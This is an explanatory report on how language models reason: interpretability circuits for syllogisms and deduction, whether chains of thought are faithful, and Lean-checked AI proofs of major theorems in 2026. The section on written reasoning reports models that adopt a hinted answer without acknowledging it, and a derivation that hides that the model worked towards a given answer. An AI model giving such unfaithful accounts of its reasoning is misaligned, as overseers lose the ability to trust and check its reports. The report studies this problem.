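Some of these components are called induction heads, but the name has little to do with inductive reasoning. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes them as copying text from the input, largely regardless of content.

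When the terms were letters, the circuit was both necessary and sufficient for the model to prefer the right answer. Switching it off eliminated that preference, while switching off all other attention heads preserved it. The same was true when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers, or "all … are" with "each … is".

With real words, the circuit was still necessary. It was also largely sufficient when the premises were true, but not when they were false, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." Other heads, which seem to encode knowledge of the world, also affected the answer. For example, replacing "pilots" with another subject shouldn't affect the choice between "people" and "blond", but with real words such replacements roughly halved the odds of the right answer on average, though the effect varied widely. With letters, they had almost no effect.

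The circuit works regardless of content in a limited sense, but that is hardly the same as understanding the word "all". *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* describes a similar circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It detects the repeated name and suppresses it, leaving "Mary". A general tendency to avoid repeated terms could also explain much of the model's performance on syllogisms.

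The results for other forms also suggest that GPT-2 Medium had no general rule. Kim and colleagues tested the 15 forms that are valid without existential import. The model got at least 60% right on only four, and on those four the circuit was necessary and sufficient. On the four forms in the second figure, the model got 4% to 24% right, while choosing at random between the two terms would get 50%. In that figure the middle term is the predicate of both premises, so that term has already appeared twice in the position the model has to fill.

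### Longer proofs and other kinds of inference

Later work covers larger models and proofs with several steps. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, three of them from the Qwen3 family. The prompts contained solved examples, and the models wrote out proofs in the same format. Their predictions were least certain at three points in each step: choosing a known fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule.

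For each decision, about 3% of the attention heads accounted for most of the model's preference. The researchers altered the facts or rules so that a model would choose differently, then copied in those heads' activity from the original run. This restored nearly all of the original preference when the model was choosing facts and rules, and 60% to 85% of it when the model was deciding whether to stop adding facts.

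Switching off about 3% of heads, chosen from all three groups, reduced the accuracy of individual steps on generated problems almost to zero. Switching off the same number of random heads did much less damage. Without the selected heads, the models still wrote steps in the right format, but the content was wrong. Their scores on general-knowledge questions fell too, though by less, so these heads aren't used only for deduction.

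This is better evidence of rule use than the GPT-2 circuit, because the heads select facts and rules that apply to arbitrary letters. But the examples showed the models which procedure to follow, and Qwen3-8B still got only about 65% of the steps right. The study doesn't show which procedure a reasoning model follows when it writes its own long chain of thought.

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies analogy in very small networks trained from scratch. The training data describes an artificial world with two groups of entities that share the same pattern of relations, like two families with the same family tree. The network learns facts about both groups and some of the matching pairs, then has to find the counterpart of an entity whose match was left out of training.

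The networks first memorised the facts, then learned to chain two relations together, and only later learned to find counterparts. By then they had arranged the two groups in similar shapes, so that one fixed shift led from any entity to its match:

counterpart ≈ entity + f

In experiments by Minegishi and colleagues, chaining relations and finding counterparts (analogy) seem to be separate skills. Holding out more examples of one had little effect on the other, and larger networks got steadily better at chaining but not at analogy. In two Gemma 2 models, the representations of matching entities moved closer together in later layers as the right answer became more likely. This evidence is mostly correlational, since the researchers didn't change these representations in Gemma to see whether the answer changed.

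Nobody has yet shown whether deduction, induction, abduction and analogy share components in one large model. Salimi and colleagues leave comparing abductive circuits with deductive and inductive ones to future work. Researchers could start by switching off the heads that Nguyen and colleagues found and testing the same model on the other three kinds of reasoning.

These circuits may not exist in frontier models. Kim and colleagues found that the circuit they studied varies even among models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Qwen 2.5 suppresses the middle term at a different position in the text, and more heads contribute in larger versions of GPT-2. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on leading commercial models because the companies keep the weights private.

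### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

With most commercial models, the chain of thought, or a summary of it, is the only evidence outsiders have of how the model reached its answer. The simplest way to test whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning is to put a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which the hint was a suggested answer. Models often adopted the suggestion and wrote a justification for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

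Tracing a model's circuits can also reveal reasoning that its written explanation leaves out. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic found cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was given an answer and wrote a plausible derivation of it. The circuit showed that the model had worked towards the given answer, but the derivation didn't mention this.

A model may also reach an answer long before it appears in the written reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their activations partway through their reasoning. On MMLU, a set of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probes were often correct from the start, well before another model could identify the answer from the text. Stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high cut token use by up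 to 80%, with similar accuracy.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probes started near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping early saved only 30%. The model backtracked or suddenly realised something mainly in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so these passages probably reflect real uncertainty. Even when a probe predicts the answer early, the later text isn't necessarily useless, because the model may be checking an answer it already favours.

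Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They took correct solutions by Gemma 2 9B, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on school mathematics, 22% on factual questions and 41% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. A version of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into a 7-billion-parameter model was less likely to carry errors forward.

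Jia and Mu conclude that written steps mostly have little effect on the answer in easy tasks and matter more in hard ones. But a model that ignores an error planted in its steps may have noticed it, since it can still check the steps against the question. The kind of error also seems to matter more than they suggest. On multi-step arithmetic, changing a number or an operation caused a wrong answer 64.5% of the time, while misleading statements did so no more than about 24% of the time.

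*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work suggesting that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. If so, the chain of thought is weakest as evidence of how a model reached its answer on short syllogisms, which a model can often judge without writing anything. It can be unreliable on long problems too. On ProLong, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected queries but wrongly gave provable conditions as the reason.

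A sound proof establishes its conclusion even if the model wrote it after choosing the answer, so checking the proof is enough to know whether the conclusion follows. But the proof doesn't establish how the model chose the answer, so predicting how the model will handle the next problem requires further tests, such as changing a premise and seeing whether the proof and the answer change together.

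## Mathematical proofs checked by computer

A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is sound. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs millions of lines long that passed this check. These proofs are far longer than the 20-level proofs in ProLong, on which models did very badly when they answered alone.

### What a proof checker verifies

In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) defines a proof as a list of formal statements A₁, …, Aₙ in which each Aᵢ either is an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, Aⱼ and "if Aⱼ then Aᵢ". This definition goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert. Published proofs leave out many steps that readers can fill in, but a formal proof includes them all. Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that people normally use a computer to check a formal proof because it has so many steps.

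Lean is a programming language for writing formal proofs. Its kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. It applies the same test whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

A proof that passes a computer checker can't contain an invalid inference unless the checker has a bug. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, since fixed, that made Lean mark a bogus short proof as correct. For important results, people now run several independently written checkers.

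The theorem in the code may also differ from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a version that covers all "natural numbers". This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

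Nobody could prove that version, so people would notice the mistake. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required n to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the statement would be empty and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

### The record of 2026

Two of the year's largest projects were formalisations, which rewrite a known proof so that a computer can check it. Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) covers the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetries.

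AI helped prove new results in two other projects. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) settles a question about quantum computers. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that implies tight limits on how the prime numbers are spread out, was proved in November. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

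| Theorem | Who wrote the proof | Proof known before? | Time | Lines of Lean code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude agents at Anthropic | Yes | 11 days | 13 million |
| Finite simple groups | AI agents directed by Axiom's staff | Yes | 24 days | 43 million |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | A research system at the company PSI, running an Anthropic model | No | Found on the third day of a run | – |
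| Riemann hypothesis | The mathematician Levent Alpöge with Claude | No | Months | 17 million |

The Fermat proof also completed a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems to formalise, as Xena's *FLT* (2026) points out.

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is about polynomials whose variables are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the squared change in the polynomial when that bit flips, averaged over all inputs. PSI's example is f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2 for half of the inputs and doesn't change it for the rest, so its influence is 0.02.

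According to the theorem, some bit always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the polynomial's variance and d its degree, however many bits there are. So a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs. An attempted proof from 2019 turned out to be fallacious, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, but Lean has checked every step of the new one.

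The Riemann proof has been checked especially thoroughly. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, dozens of people compiled the code, and two tools confirmed that it proves that exact statement. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors. A readable version is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page draft from two days after the announcement reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright.

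OpenAI's release of 6 October was broader but less uniform, with 722 papers, about 45% of which had some Lean code. OpenAI later withdrew three papers, none of which had code, over a sign error. Code doesn't always cover a paper's main result, though. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't even state the main theorem. For one paper on a problem open since 1960, the code proves only a corollary.

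### Fermat's Last Theorem: dozens of agents and one graph

People devised the overall strategy for the Fermat proof. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and Claude followed a simplified version by three other mathematicians. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the company's staff wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally commented on priorities. Dozens of Claude agents wrote and proved the intermediate statements.

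The first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab helped to build (DAPLab, 2026).

Prove2Me keeps all the statements in a graph that links each theorem to the ones its proof relies on. An agent can pick an unproved statement, prove it by assuming simpler statements, and leave those for other agents to prove. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems.

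Lean checked each proof as it came in, so no agent had to trust another's reasoning. But Lean rejects a failed proof without showing whether the statement itself is false, and agents could waste days trying to prove a false one. So before starting on a statement, they usually had other agents check whether it was true.

On the last day, an objection from another agent prompted one agent to recheck a lemma it had approved. It found that the lemma was false and that it had missed this by cancelling a multiplication that can't be cancelled. On a 12-hour clock, for example, doubling 3 o'clock and doubling 9 o'clock both give 6 o'clock, so cancelling the doubling would wrongly imply that 3 o'clock and 9 o'clock are the same.

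### Finite simple groups: a blueprint for 15,000 pages

People took a larger part in formalising the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The finished formalisation follows the original proof.

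Lean's main contribution here was to expose errors in the published work, because it rejects proofs with gaps. Most were minor, such as wrong table entries or missing assumptions, but 34 noteworthy deviations needed resolving. The most serious involved the published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, so the Lean proof uses a different one.

The statement of the classification is much harder to check than Fermat's, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. These include definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and in November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. If one of them described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false.

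### Why errors stop multiplying

If a model writes N theorems in one pass and gets each right with independent probability p, the whole proof is correct with probability pᴺ. For 29,511 theorems and p = 99.9%, that is about one in seven trillion.

With a checker, the model can discard each failed proof and try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the model needs 1/p attempts per theorem on average, or N/p for N theorems. Even if only half of all attempts succeeded, about 59,000 attempts would be enough.

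When a computer checks the proof, a model can get past a step that it usually gets wrong because it needs only one correct attempt, unlike with the voting method that solved the million-move Tower of Hanoi.

Some theorems are too hard for a model to prove whole, however often it tries, so splitting them up matters as much as checking. The Fermat proof has about 533,000 lemmas besides its theorems, and averages fewer than 20 lines per statement, excluding generated boilerplate. The finite simple groups code averages 21 lines per definition or theorem.

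In ProLong, models had none of these advantages. They had to answer in a single response, could save intermediate results only in their own text, and got no warning when they overlooked a fact. Most were also limited to 64,000 tokens for a whole problem, while the Fermat agents wrote about six billion tokens, or 200,000 per theorem.

Better models may explain part of the difference, because the one used for the Fermat proof was newer than those in ProLong. But it also had trouble keeping track of its progress. The agents failed at first, until the graph recorded what they had proved and what remained.

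### Why proving takes more than deduction

A checker can confirm that a lemma follows, but a person or model must first guess a lemma that is true, useful and easier to prove than the goal. According to Anthropic, Claude tests such guesses by trying to prove parts of them in Lean, much as it would run a numerical simulation.

Analogy helps to find these statements. An agent had expected one step in the Fermat project to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part "in disguise". The Riemann proof adapts an argument that works for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials. Mathematicians proved the corresponding statement for function fields long ago, and Alpöge steered Claude towards that comparison.

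The Fermat agents also used abduction. When Lean rejected a file with several "Ambiguous term" errors, Claude inferred that the cause was two unrelated objects in the library that were both called Gamma. These episodes show that the models can make such inferences. They don't show how often the inferences are correct, especially since Claude chose most of the published excerpts.

New theorems are better evidence that a model can conjecture and reason by analogy than formalisations are, because the main ideas of a formalised proof have already been published. Buzzard, who has a grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's formalisation of it (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*).

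The new results differ in how much of the guessing people did. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

### Failed attempts, unchecked proofs and other subjects

A list of proved theorems doesn't show how many others the models failed to prove. In August, a Claude model attempted the Riemann hypothesis and failed, although it improved a known lower bound on how many of the relevant cases satisfy the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes that attempt, but many failures probably go unreported. To measure a success rate, researchers would have to choose the problems in advance and publish every outcome.

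It is also unclear how well models do without a checker. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that AI has become "remarkably good" at both formal and informal proofs. Roughly 400 of OpenAI's papers had no Lean code. Three withdrawals would be a very low error rate only if people had read the rest carefully, and the day after the release, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. A fairer test would give one model the same theorems with and without Lean, then formalise the unaided proofs to find their errors.

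People's unchecked proofs can be wrong too. On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, someone else's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared online. Torres notes that readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

Outside mathematics, a model can still split a problem into parts and record its results, but there is often nothing like Lean to catch its errors. Lean could confirm that a diagnosis follows from certain premises about a patient, but not that those premises are true or that no other disease fits better. To judge those, the model would have to rely on its own judgement or on review by people or other models. In the Fermat project, reviews by other agents caught many mistakes, but on the last day alone, agents found two false lemmas that had passed review.
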